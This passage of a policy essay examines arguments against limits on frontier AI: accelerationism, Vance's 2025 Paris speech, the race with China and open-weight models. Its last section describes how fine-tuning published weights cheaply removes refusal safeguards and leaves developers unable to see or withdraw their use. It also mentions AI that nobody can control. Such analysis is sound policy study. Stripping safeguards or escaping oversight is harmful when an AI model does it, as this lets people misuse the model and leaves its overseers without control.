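Even if all three premises hold for one limit, other limits could still be justified. An accelerationist could reply that officials can't tell good limits from bad ones, so rejecting all limits is safer. But if the future is too complex for officials to judge the danger, it is also too complex for investors to know that the danger is small. And if withholding a life-saving AI is murder, releasing one that kills people is at least as bad, so calling delay murder doesn't help decide whether to release an AI.

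### A break-even calculation

Some arithmetic shows what the third premise requires. These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a one-year delay forgoes 6 million averted deaths, roughly a tenth of all the deaths in the world each year, and that extinction would kill 8 billion people. The delay saves more lives than it costs if

reduction in extinction risk × 8 billion > 6 million.

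The break-even point is 6 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points, which is about one chance in 1,300. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Risk reduction needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.075 |
| The limit delays only a tenth of the benefits | 0.0075 |
| AI would have averted 60 million deaths, nearly all of that year's total | 0.75 |
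| The one-year limit lasts 20 years | 1.5 |
| The delay has a one-in-ten chance of working | 0.75 if it works |
| Extinction also prevents 100 billion future lives | 0.0056 |

AI can't avert more deaths in a year than would otherwise occur, so if only the deaths of people alive today count, the threshold for a delay that really lasts one year can't go much above 0.75 percentage points, however good AI turns out to be. Other benefits, such as less illness and poverty, would raise the threshold. The 20-year row suggests that the accelerationists' strongest argument is that temporary limits become permanent.

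Counting future people sharply lowers the break-even point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on a utilitarian view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Someone who thinks it is no loss if a person never comes to exist can reject that calculation. Andreessen can't easily do so, since he thinks the world is "dramatically underpopulated" and wants 50 billion people or more. The larger the future population he expects, the more he should worry about extinction. If extinction meant losing 50 billion lives, the break-even point in the original example would fall to 0.012 percentage points.

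Whether delay is justified then depends heavily on the overall level of risk. If AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, removing a hundredth of that risk is more than enough to justify a year's delay in the original example. If the chance is 0.1%, the delay has to remove three-quarters of it, and if the chance is below 0.075%, even removing all of it would not justify the delay. A delay that increases the risk, say by handing the lead to a more reckless developer, is not justified at any level. Nobody has measured how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. Buterin thinks a year in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency, but that is also a guess, and it supports a well-timed delay more than an early one.

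Most of the disagreement is therefore about probabilities rather than whether lives matter. Andreessen's position makes sense if the danger is tiny or if limits can't reduce it, but he doesn't argue for either in any detail in the manifesto.

### Permission or a duty to build

The manifesto does more than defend companies' permission to build. Andreessen calls advancing technology "one of the most virtuous things that we can do", quotes the physicist David Deutsch on a "duty to be optimistic", and ends by declaring that it is time to build. Anyone promoting a duty to build would be a norm entrepreneur, because people could then blame companies for holding back, which they cannot do under the permissive status quo.

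In practice, accelerationists direct their blame at people who want to slow others down. Neither founding text condemns a company that chooses not to build something, and such companies show little sign of feeling they owe anyone an explanation. So in disputes over limits on AI, accelerationists are mainly antipreneurs, and they use the duty to build as an argument for leaving developers alone. On nuclear power, by contrast, the existing rules are strict and Andreessen wants to change them.

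Andreessen also describes techno-optimism as "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Meyer (2023) disagrees in the title of *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer is surely right that the manifesto is political, because it takes sides on policy by naming central planning and the Precautionary Principle as enemies.

### Routes into government

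By 2026 journalists were using "accelerationist" to describe not just e/acc but a whole wing of Silicon Valley and the president's AI policy. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) uses the word this way without mentioning e/acc. Andreessen's firm still promoted the manifesto, though, and in January 2026 it reissued a podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss it.

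Andreessen is the clearest personal link between the movement and the government. Basu reports that by September 2026 he sat on the president's science council. In October 2023, Axios reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, listened to him and would host him at a forum on AI a week after the manifesto appeared. A prominent investor might have received the council seat and the forum invitation without any manifesto, so they don't show that e/acc gained him this access.

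David Sacks, an investor and co-host of the *All-In* podcast, has had more visible influence on policy. He was Trump's AI "czar" for the first year of the current term and now co-chairs the science council. In May 2026, White House officials alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos model considered a 90-day review of frontier models before release. According to Basu, Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in AI and that the wait could slow American laboratories while China moved ahead. The voluntary scheme Trump set up in June allows at most 30 days.

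This is good evidence that an argument about the harm of delay helped weaken a specific limit, although that harm was losing a lead over China rather than losing lives. It is not evidence that Sacks got the argument from e/acc.

Trump's own views only resemble accelerationism. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, calls him an accelerationist "from the start", but attributes his enthusiasm to the race with China, data-centre construction, the stock market and the attention of technology executives. He could value all of these without accepting accelerationism's thermodynamic theory.

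The administration's attacks on effective altruism in September 2026 are harder to trace to e/acc. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that senior figures had made the movement a target, and *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described officials casting its members as the enemy. The founders of e/acc had targeted the same movement four years earlier, also with mockery. The officials may have borrowed the idea, perhaps through investors who knew people in both groups. They also had a more immediate reason, because Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had just set off a public alarm about AI, and the *All-In* hosts were already calling the alarm an orchestrated "doomer" campaign.

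## Safety recast as overregulation at the 2025 Paris summit

In February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, made a milder form of the accelerationists' argument at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He argued that too much regulation was a greater danger than too little. This is a counter-frame, a description of an issue that makes the proposed norm look like the problem.

### How a counter-frame works

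Framing an issue means selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy. During the Cold War, for example, American news coverage often treated civil wars abroad as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as aggressors and recommended supporting the other side.

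A frame can change people's choices without changing the facts. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When it was described as leaving 400 people to die, which is the same outcome, 22% chose it.

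Applied to frontier AI, the two frames look roughly like this:

| | Safety frame | Counter-frame |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI could cause catastrophic harm | Societies could miss the benefits of AI |
| Cause | Developers build systems they can't reliably control | Governments regulate too early, and large companies encourage them |
| Judgement | Developers are reckless | Regulators are timid or serve incumbents |
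| Remedy | Tests, red lines and other limits | Fewer rules, more power plants and chip factories |

The cause people assign to a problem matters most for policy. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reports that how activists diagnose a problem tends to narrow the solutions that seem reasonable. Someone who blames regulation for a problem will rarely accept more regulation as the solution.

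A frame doesn't always persuade its audience, and a counter-frame can even help the side it targets. Benford and Snow found that a counter-frame puts campaigners on the defensive for a while but often forces them to explain their proposals more clearly. In 1989, Chinese student protesters expected officials to call them counter-revolutionary, so they presented their demands as reforms.

### Three standard arguments against reform

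The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1991 that opponents of reform had relied on the same three arguments for two centuries. Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, summarises them and adds recent examples:

- Perversity: the reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. Seat-belt laws will cost lives because drivers who feel safer will take more risks.
- Futility: the reform will make no real difference. Background checks on gun buyers will do nothing to reduce gun violence.
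- Jeopardy: the reform will endanger something valuable. Mask mandates in a pandemic will erode personal freedom.

Perversity, futility and jeopardy arguments all appear in the debate about AI. The perversity argument is that safety rules strengthen the companies they are supposed to restrain. The futility argument is that a limit achieves nothing because developers elsewhere will carry on, and those who make it usually point to China. Jeopardy arguments are warnings about lost growth, lost cures or lost free speech. An opponent can't consistently claim that a rule will both worsen a problem and leave it unchanged, but can combine either claim with a warning about other harms.

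Hirschman thought people made these arguments far more often than the facts justified, partly because a paradox sounds clever, but he didn't think the arguments were always wrong. Sunstein agrees, but also finds cases that support each of them. Even the seat-belt example has some basis, since the economist Sam Peltzman found that riskier driving offset the benefit of safety rules. Sunstein points out that this is evidence of futility rather than perversity.

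Hirschman also criticised reformers' stock arguments, including the warning that disaster will follow unless people act at once. Campaigners for AI limits often give this warning. Classifying an argument this way therefore doesn't refute it, but helps identify the evidence it needs.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The Bletchley Park meeting had been a "Safety" summit, but France called its own an "Action" summit. The organisers arranged the programme around five themes, and safety became part of one of them, "trust in AI".

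According to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025), President Emmanuel Macron wanted to promote an optimistic vision, with innovation and investment among the main themes. The Journal's *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on 'ethical' AI* reports that he used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI over five years. He also advertised France's nuclear power stations to companies that needed electricity, with the slogan "plug, baby, plug".

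France had already resisted some limits in November 2023, when it joined Germany and Italy in proposing that the EU's AI Act rely on codes of conduct for the large models that underlie many AI products. But Macron also called for global rules and described Europe as a "third way" between the United States and China, according to *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). That makes France more a competitor entrepreneur than an antipreneur, because it wanted international norms for AI but with different content.

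At Bletchley Park, governments acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The Paris declaration, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), instead lists priorities such as narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration and making AI environmentally sustainable. It says AI should be safe, commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments companies made there, but adds none for frontier models. The word "risks" appears once, in a sentence about the integrity of information.

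Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, criticised a leaked draft for leaving out the dangers and offering no concrete proposals to keep powerful systems under control. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

Vance's speech on 11 February can't have caused these omissions, because all the EU's member states had endorsed the declaration by the evening of 6 February, as the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows. The Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) went out to delegations the next day with only a minor change to its title. American diplomats may have influenced earlier drafts, but the hosts' priorities are enough to explain the omissions.

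### Two refusals

The Canadian government's list of signatories has 58 states, including China, India, Germany and Japan, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* gives 61 countries and the same two organisations. By either count, about twice as many states signed as at Bletchley Park, but the United States, which has most of the leading developers, did not sign.

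Britain also refused to sign, apparently for the opposite reason: it thought the declaration did too little. A spokesman for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said the government agreed with much of the text but found too little in it about national security and too little "practical clarity on global governance". The spokesman denied that Britain was following the United States. The denial doesn't prove much, because a government that wanted good relations with Washington would have said the same, but Britain's refusal is still poor evidence that it had accepted the American framing.

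The American reasons for refusing to sign are harder to determine because Vance didn't mention the declaration in his speech. He objected to international rules that would strangle AI, to governments and non-profits that promote social agendas through it, and to partnerships with authoritarian regimes. The declaration called for international cooperation on governance, referred to gender equality and linguistic diversity, and was signed by China. Any of these could explain the refusal. Compliance costs can't explain it, because the declaration wasn't binding and didn't limit what American companies could build.

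### Vance's case against regulation

Vance's central claim was a jeopardy argument. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (Roll Call transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He compared AI with the steam engine and said AI's benefits would never arrive if overregulation kept innovators from taking risks.

Almost nobody defends excessive regulation, so a claim of overregulation needs an example of an excessive rule. Vance named two European laws: the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers privacy. He said the GDPR burdens small firms with endless compliance costs and has led some to block European users. Neither law is an AI safety rule. There were few such rules to cite, because the AI Act's first bans had applied for only nine days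 and its duties for general-purpose models were almost six months away.

He also argued that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents", which is a perversity argument and needs a fuller examination.

The speech also linked AI governance with censorship. Vance mocked image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, and promised that American AI would be free from ideological bias. This tactic reverses the decoupling that Bower and Lantis described, in which opponents separate a new norm from one that people already accept. Vance instead attached safety to a practice that his audience at home disliked. But testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon does not affect how an image generator depicts Washington.

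Vance denied that AI threatened jobs, saying it "will never replace human beings" and would make workers more productive and better paid. The policy researcher Miles Brundage had helped build a team on the subject before leaving OpenAI. In *Emergency blog post*, he called Vance's optimism notable but said that such an outcome would be hard to achieve and that nobody had a plan to ensure it.

The speech contains almost no futility arguments. The closest is its best-known line, that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", but this means only that safety work won't win a race, and nobody proposed safety tests for that purpose.

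Vance supported some limits on AI, promising to protect AI technology and chips from theft and to keep adversaries from acquiring dangerous capabilities. Near the end of his speech, he said that safety concerns should not all be dismissed, but that governments should concentrate on the opportunity (lmmx, 2025, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*). Brundage thought this acknowledged safety more strongly, in some respects, than the leaked declaration did. Still, Vance didn't say what evidence of danger would justify a new rule, so supporters of limits had no stated standard to meet.

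Vance also warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. Adamson and Madhani noted that he had previously suggested rethinking American commitments to NATO if Europe acted against Elon Musk's social network, X. If European governments later softened their rules, fear of American retaliation could explain the change as well as persuasion could.

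*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the speech as a case for permissionless innovation. It described earlier summits as pessimistic, with "anti-innovation interest groups" trying to slow or pause AI. Some campaigners did want a pause, but the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits produced only declarations and voluntary promises. Vance's supporters were therefore attacking a much stronger safety agenda than the one governments had adopted.

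### Do safety rules serve incumbents?

Vance told the delegates to be suspicious when "a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations". Economists call this danger regulatory capture, in which an industry influences its regulators for its own benefit. *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally*, published by From the New World, goes further and alleges that leading AI companies colluded to spread a "Doomsayer" story. That allegation would require proof that they coordinated, because companies and campaigners can give similar warnings independently.

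A rule can favour incumbents even if nobody intended it to. This happens when the rule applies to small companies, costs them proportionately more than large ones, and adds noticeably to the other obstacles they face. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05% of it, while a company with $10 million spends half. But if the rule exempts every company with revenue below $500 million, only the larger companies pay, and the rule slightly favours their smaller competitors.

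Rules on frontier AI mostly exempt smaller developers from the heaviest duties. California's law puts its main duties on the largest developers, and the EU presumes that its strictest duties apply only above a high threshold of computing power. A newcomer training a frontier model must also pay for chips and electricity, which cost far more than writing a safety framework. Licensing is a more serious concern because an official could delay a newcomer's licence while established companies kept selling their existing models, and those companies would have a reason to encourage the delay.

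The best evidence for the argument comes from privacy law. Garrett Johnson and colleagues tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that they used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors a week after GDPR enforcement began. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated. The GDPR applies to small firms as well as large ones, so it is a better guide to broad AI rules than to rules for a few frontier developers.

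The evidence is mixed on whether large AI developers generally see safety rules as protection from competitors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, which fits that theory. But in Paris he dismissed the need for further restrictions in Europe, which does not fit it, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for more attention to the risks. Business groups weren't asking for more rules either. Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, praised Vance's speech and criticised American states for proposing European-style laws.

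Brundage agrees that governments should watch for capture, and says he left OpenAI partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously. But he notes that people outside the large companies also warn of serious risks, and that an international scientific report on those risks seemed well protected from industry influence. He adds that some company leaders kept raising the alarm under an administration that disliked hearing it, even though they had little to gain by doing so.

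A rule that benefits incumbents may still be a good rule. Aircraft certification is expensive and probably protects established manufacturers, but crashes are still a real danger. To limit regulatory capture, a legislature can exempt small companies, publish its contacts with lobbyists or give the testing to people with no stake in the industry. Dropping the rule would remove the safety protection along with the incumbents' advantage. An industry can also use its influence to get weak rules, or none, so Vance's question about who benefits applies equally to deregulation.

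### New names and a new declaration

On 14 February 2025, three days after the speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Richards soon cited the change as a sign that other countries saw the need to "reframe the conversation".

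The new name suited the American frame, but it is weak evidence that Vance persuaded anyone. Much of the institute's work stayed the same. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes the institute as developing "safety cases" (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and ways to evaluate AI systems. The change also matched Britain's stated reason for refusing the Paris declaration, and three days is a short time to plan a new remit.

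The United States followed in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The framing of safety as overregulation clearly shaped this official explanation. Yet the centre kept the task of testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Brundage had written from Paris that security might have more staying power than safety, which had a bad reputation in some circles. He was largely right. Trump's voluntary testing scheme of June 2026 also focuses on cyber capabilities.

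At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, and this time the United States and Britain joined China among them. The text was voluntary and required no limits on models, so the American signature didn't mean that Washington had accepted the safety frame. American officials continued to oppose global governance of AI, including at the United Nations later that year. The Paris declaration had also been voluntary, which suggests that the administration objected in 2025 to its themes or politics more than to any burden it imposed.

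### Were the rules excessive?

Some complaints about European regulation were well founded. The GDPR helped larger suppliers, at least at first. The AI Act set deadlines for high-risk uses before anyone had written the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. Brundage, who supports safety regulation, shared some of Vance's concerns about bureaucracy and broad scope. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, told the summit that AI had to be safe but also promised to "cut red tape".

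*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, makes the more general argument that legislators forecast technology badly and that early statutes have hidden drawbacks, including capture and biased enforcement. It favors letting judges adapt existing law case by case, and denies that this defends the status quo. The approach has advantages for harms that a court can put right, such as an unfair loan decision. But a court usually hears a case after someone has suffered harm, and a judgment can't undo a catastrophe. Leaving frontier AI to the courts would also preserve the permissive status quo in practice until someone won a case.

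The Commission acted on the complaints in November 2025 by proposing the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The European Parliament and the member states approved the part on AI in 2026, and it is now law. It postpones the duties for high-risk uses. The Commission put its proposals on privacy and other data rules in a separate bill.

Vance may have added to the pressure for these changes, but European leaders also had their own reasons. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a report for the Commission that regulation was holding back European technology companies. The Commission announced on the day Vance spoke that it planned to withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, so it could hardly have prepared that decision in response to his speech.

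Critics thought the simplification went too far. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, said the omnibus would "let loose unsafe AI systems in the EU". Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite her statement and Vance's line about hand-wringing as examples of a debate that treats safety and innovation as zero-sum. Their criticism of the slogans is fair, but some rules do force a choice between the two. Giving companies time to follow a published standard may reduce safety only slightly, but people who apply for jobs in the meantime will have less protection against a biased screening system.

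Neither side's complaints about the omnibus tell us much about rules for frontier models, because the delay didn't affect those.

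## The argument that limits would give China the lead

Vance made almost no futility arguments in Paris, but they are common in Washington, usually joined to a warning that limits would let China take the lead. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The country that leads in AI will have decisive military and economic power.
2. Limits slow the country that adopts them.
3. China would not accept equivalent limits, or would not keep them.
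4. Therefore, limits on AI endanger American security.

### Who has made the argument

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes many of the Americans who have used it, including those from 2023 and 2025 below:

- July 2023: Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Congress that pausing American AI development would only hand power to adversaries with different values.
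- January 2025: President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on AI and called its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership.
- March 2025: OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for federal pre-emption of state laws on frontier models.
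- May 2025: Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations".
- May 2026: the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said keeping the lead over China was "of utmost importance" and that he did not want to stifle innovation, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.
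- September 2026: Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins".

Someone can cite China without being an antipreneur. In its submission to the same 2025 consultation, Anthropic asked the government to build up its ability to assess any powerful AI system, which would help a testing regime. Amodei objected in 2023 to a pause by one country, and that objection leaves room for limits that bind both the United States and China.

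### How much a lead is worth

The American and Chinese governments both think AI matters a great deal to national power. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) lists better intelligence, targeting and command among the military advantages, and quotes China's latest five-year plan on the need to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. It is less clear that a lead would be decisive, because that depends on how long it lasts. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for a temporary advantage.

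Those figures don't settle the matter, because a test score measures how well a model performs, not how many copies of it a country can run. That depends on chips, which are a separate source of advantage. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending his government's export policy, so his estimate is hardly neutral.

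A narrow gap can also support the race argument, since a country two months ahead will lose its lead if it stops for three. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, even a short lead might grow. Abiri's point is strongest for ordinary military and commercial uses, where a rival loses rather little by getting the same tool six months later.

### What limits cost

If American laboratories are six months ahead and pause training for six months while China does not, they lose the whole lead. The government preview in Trump's voluntary scheme delays a release by at most 30 days, and the company can train its next model in the meantime. It may lose some revenue, but its research need not slow down much. The 90-day review that David Sacks and industry leaders opposed would have slowed companies more, though still far less than a 90-day pause on training.

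Abiri goes further and argues that well-designed rules often help innovation. Much of the research on this concerns environmental law, and one review that Abiri cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. This is a good reason to doubt that every rule is ruinous, but it can't show that a ban on training larger models would have little effect on competitiveness, because such a ban is meant to slow developers down.

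Sam Altman, whose company had warned of being overtaken by 2030, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observes that this undercuts the industry's usual claim that it cannot leave the race. However, a company takes less risk when it chooses when to slow down than when it follows an official timetable.

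Some limits could even protect an American lead. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. If the accusation is right, requiring laboratories to guard their models may help the United States more than an extra month of progress that those entities would also get.

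### Whether China would keep to a limit

China already regulates AI, in some ways more strictly than the United States. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require algorithm filings, security assessments and adherence to "core socialist values". But officials dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that Beijing is deliberately lenient to give its companies a short-term advantage. So the Chinese government will restrain its developers for political control and loosen the restraints to help them compete. We can infer little from this about whether it would accept a cap on dangerous capabilities.

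Nobody has tested that, because no such cap exists and Washington isn't offering one. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, not Xi, warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The allegations of theft are a fair reason for distrust, but they support a demand for verification at least as well as they support having no limits. Amodei has proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to check each other's compliance. Checking would be difficult because the same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one, so inspectors couldn't simply count them as they count missiles. China's expected cheating is a serious objection to a treaty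 on training unless that problem can be solved, in which case it is an objection only to limits that America adopts alone.

### When racing pays

A small table makes the disagreement more exact. Suppose the United States and China each either limit frontier AI or race to build it. Each cell lists the outcome for the United States first, then the outcome for China. Higher numbers are better, and the values are only illustrative.

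| | China limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States limits** | 3, 3 | 0, *x* |
| **United States races** | *x*, 0 | 1, 1 |

*x* is a country's payoff from racing while the other holds back. It equals 3, plus the value of the lead, minus the extra danger the country brings on itself by building AI without safeguards.

If the lead is worth more than the danger, *x* is above 3, say 4. The United States then does better by racing whether China limits (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). The same is true for China, so the result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get by both limiting. Neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back, because each gains by breaking it. An agreement could work only if inspectors caught a cheat before it got far ahead, or if the penalty were large enough, since either would lower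 *x*.

If the danger outweighs the lead, *x* is below 3. Say it is 2. Racing is still the best response to a country that races, but the best response to a country that limits is now to limit as well (3 against 2). This is an assurance game, in which each side would hold back if it were sure of the other. How sure it has to be depends on *x*. If *p* is the probability that China limits, the United States can expect 3*p* from limiting and *xp* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so limiting is better when

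*p* > 1 / (4 − *x*).

If *x* is 2, the United States should limit advanced AI if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same. If *x* is 2.8, it needs to be more than 83% sure. If *x* is above 3, it should not set limits even if it is certain that China will.

People who make the race argument are in effect assuming a prisoner's dilemma, and they may be right about some limits. A country that stops training larger models while its rival continues could lose a great deal. But letting AI decide on its own to launch a nuclear weapon gives a country little advantage and puts it in great danger, which looks much more like an assurance game. The two governments may also see the same limit differently. If only one of them believes that *x* is 4, it will race, and the other will then do best to race too, so one government's mistaken belief is enough to start a race that neither needed.

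### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri's main reply is that even if a country gains speed by removing safeguards, the AI it builds may itself threaten national security. Abiri expects large-scale cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then help with biological weapons for groups that could not have made them before, and eventually AI that nobody can control. If both countries remove their safeguards, each is exposed to the dangers the other creates as well as its own. The paper's title adapts "mutually assured destruction", the Cold War doctrine that neither side could survive a nuclear exchange.

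A supporter of the race argument can accept nearly all of this. In the table, both countries are worse off when both race, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Abiri's conclusion that the only way to win is not to play follows only if a country that limits alone does better than one that joins the race. For that to be true, the 0 in the table would have to be more than 1.

Evidence that the gap between American and Chinese AI is shrinking weakens the case for unilateral limits as well as the case for racing. If Chinese laboratories are only months behind, American limits will not keep a dangerous capability out of the world for long, especially since many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download.

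Abiri could answer that new dangers tend to appear first in the most advanced models, most of which are American, and that a few months' warning gives people time to repair software or prepare vaccines. This is a good answer when the limit is a test or a security rule, which reduces the American lead only slightly, but a weaker one when the limit is a long pause by the United States alone.

### What China says and wants

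In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, to master high-end chips and basic software and to prepare for "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. Chinese policy has pursued both aims. China signed the Paris declaration that the United States refused to sign, and in July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. At the White House that September, Xi said AI must always remain under human control, and he repeated this in Shenzhen.

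These positions suit China's interests. Roytburg reports that Beijing presents the new organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI, so that a few American companies don't dominate it. He also reports that looser American controls on chips were among Xi's main requests in September. Lonergan adds that China sees AI as a possible threat to the Party's rule and to international security. A country that is behind can also gain from rules that slow the leader. Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because America was ahead.

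Xi may still be sincere, since a government can both fear a technology and want to catch up in it. But the steps China has announced would mainly spread access to AI and do not cap what a Chinese laboratory may build. That makes China a competitor entrepreneur, like France at the Paris summit.

### The channel for AI incidents

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the proposal did not include chip export controls.

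After the leaders' summit in Washington that week, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November. According to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, still calls it AI.

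The published terms give little detail. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not define "incident". Lonergan notes that the arrangement has no means of verification or enforcement and does not restrain either country's AI development, so she classes it as a confidence-building measure, not arms control. It could still be valuable, because an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network might leave a government only minutes to decide how to respond (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*).

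By mid-November there was little sign of progress. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release, but China's public summary did not mention this. On 18 November, *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) still described the channel as something the leaders might set up. The leaders met the next day. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel is open or that the November exchange took place separately. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

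The incident channel is compatible with the race argument because sending an alert slows neither side down. American officials took care that the channel would not lead to limits on development. On the day of the September talks at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Washington took a similar approach to space weapons, supporting voluntary transparency while resisting a treaty. The channel may likewise be a defensive concession, but rivals have reason to want a hotline even if nobody is pressing them for more. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union set up centres to reduce nuclear risk while both still had enormous arsenals.

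An agreement that Bessent described on 20 November is harder to reconcile with the argument. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope is uncertain because he referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions" in the same sentence, and the second phrase might exclude most uses of an armed drone. He also said that competition with China would not affect the agreement. If so, the administration accepts that at least one limit would not give China the lead, and that China's promise to observe it is worth having even without a published way to verify it.

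## Open-source advocates and controls on model weights

Any limit on AI becomes harder to enforce once a developer has published a model for anyone to download. Many programmers and researchers, and some large companies, defend the freedom to publish models. Their views vary more than those of accelerationists, and some support safety rules in general.

### What releasing the weights does

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its response to any input. Most leading American developers keep their best models' weights private and let customers send requests over the internet. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models open source, but the term strictly requires more, and Fortune (2025) noted that many people think Meta's Llama models don't qualify.

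Even a very large model can run outside a data centre. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights that fits on two desktop computers. Someone running it this way needs no account, and Meta can't see what they ask it to do.

The owner can also train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its weights, and anyone with the weights can adjust them again to undo this. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that removing the safeguards from one recent Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

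Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. A company can correct or withdraw a closed model the same day it discovers that the model helps people build weapons. Once it has published the weights, it can only ask people to delete their copies, some of which they may have renamed and built into other products.

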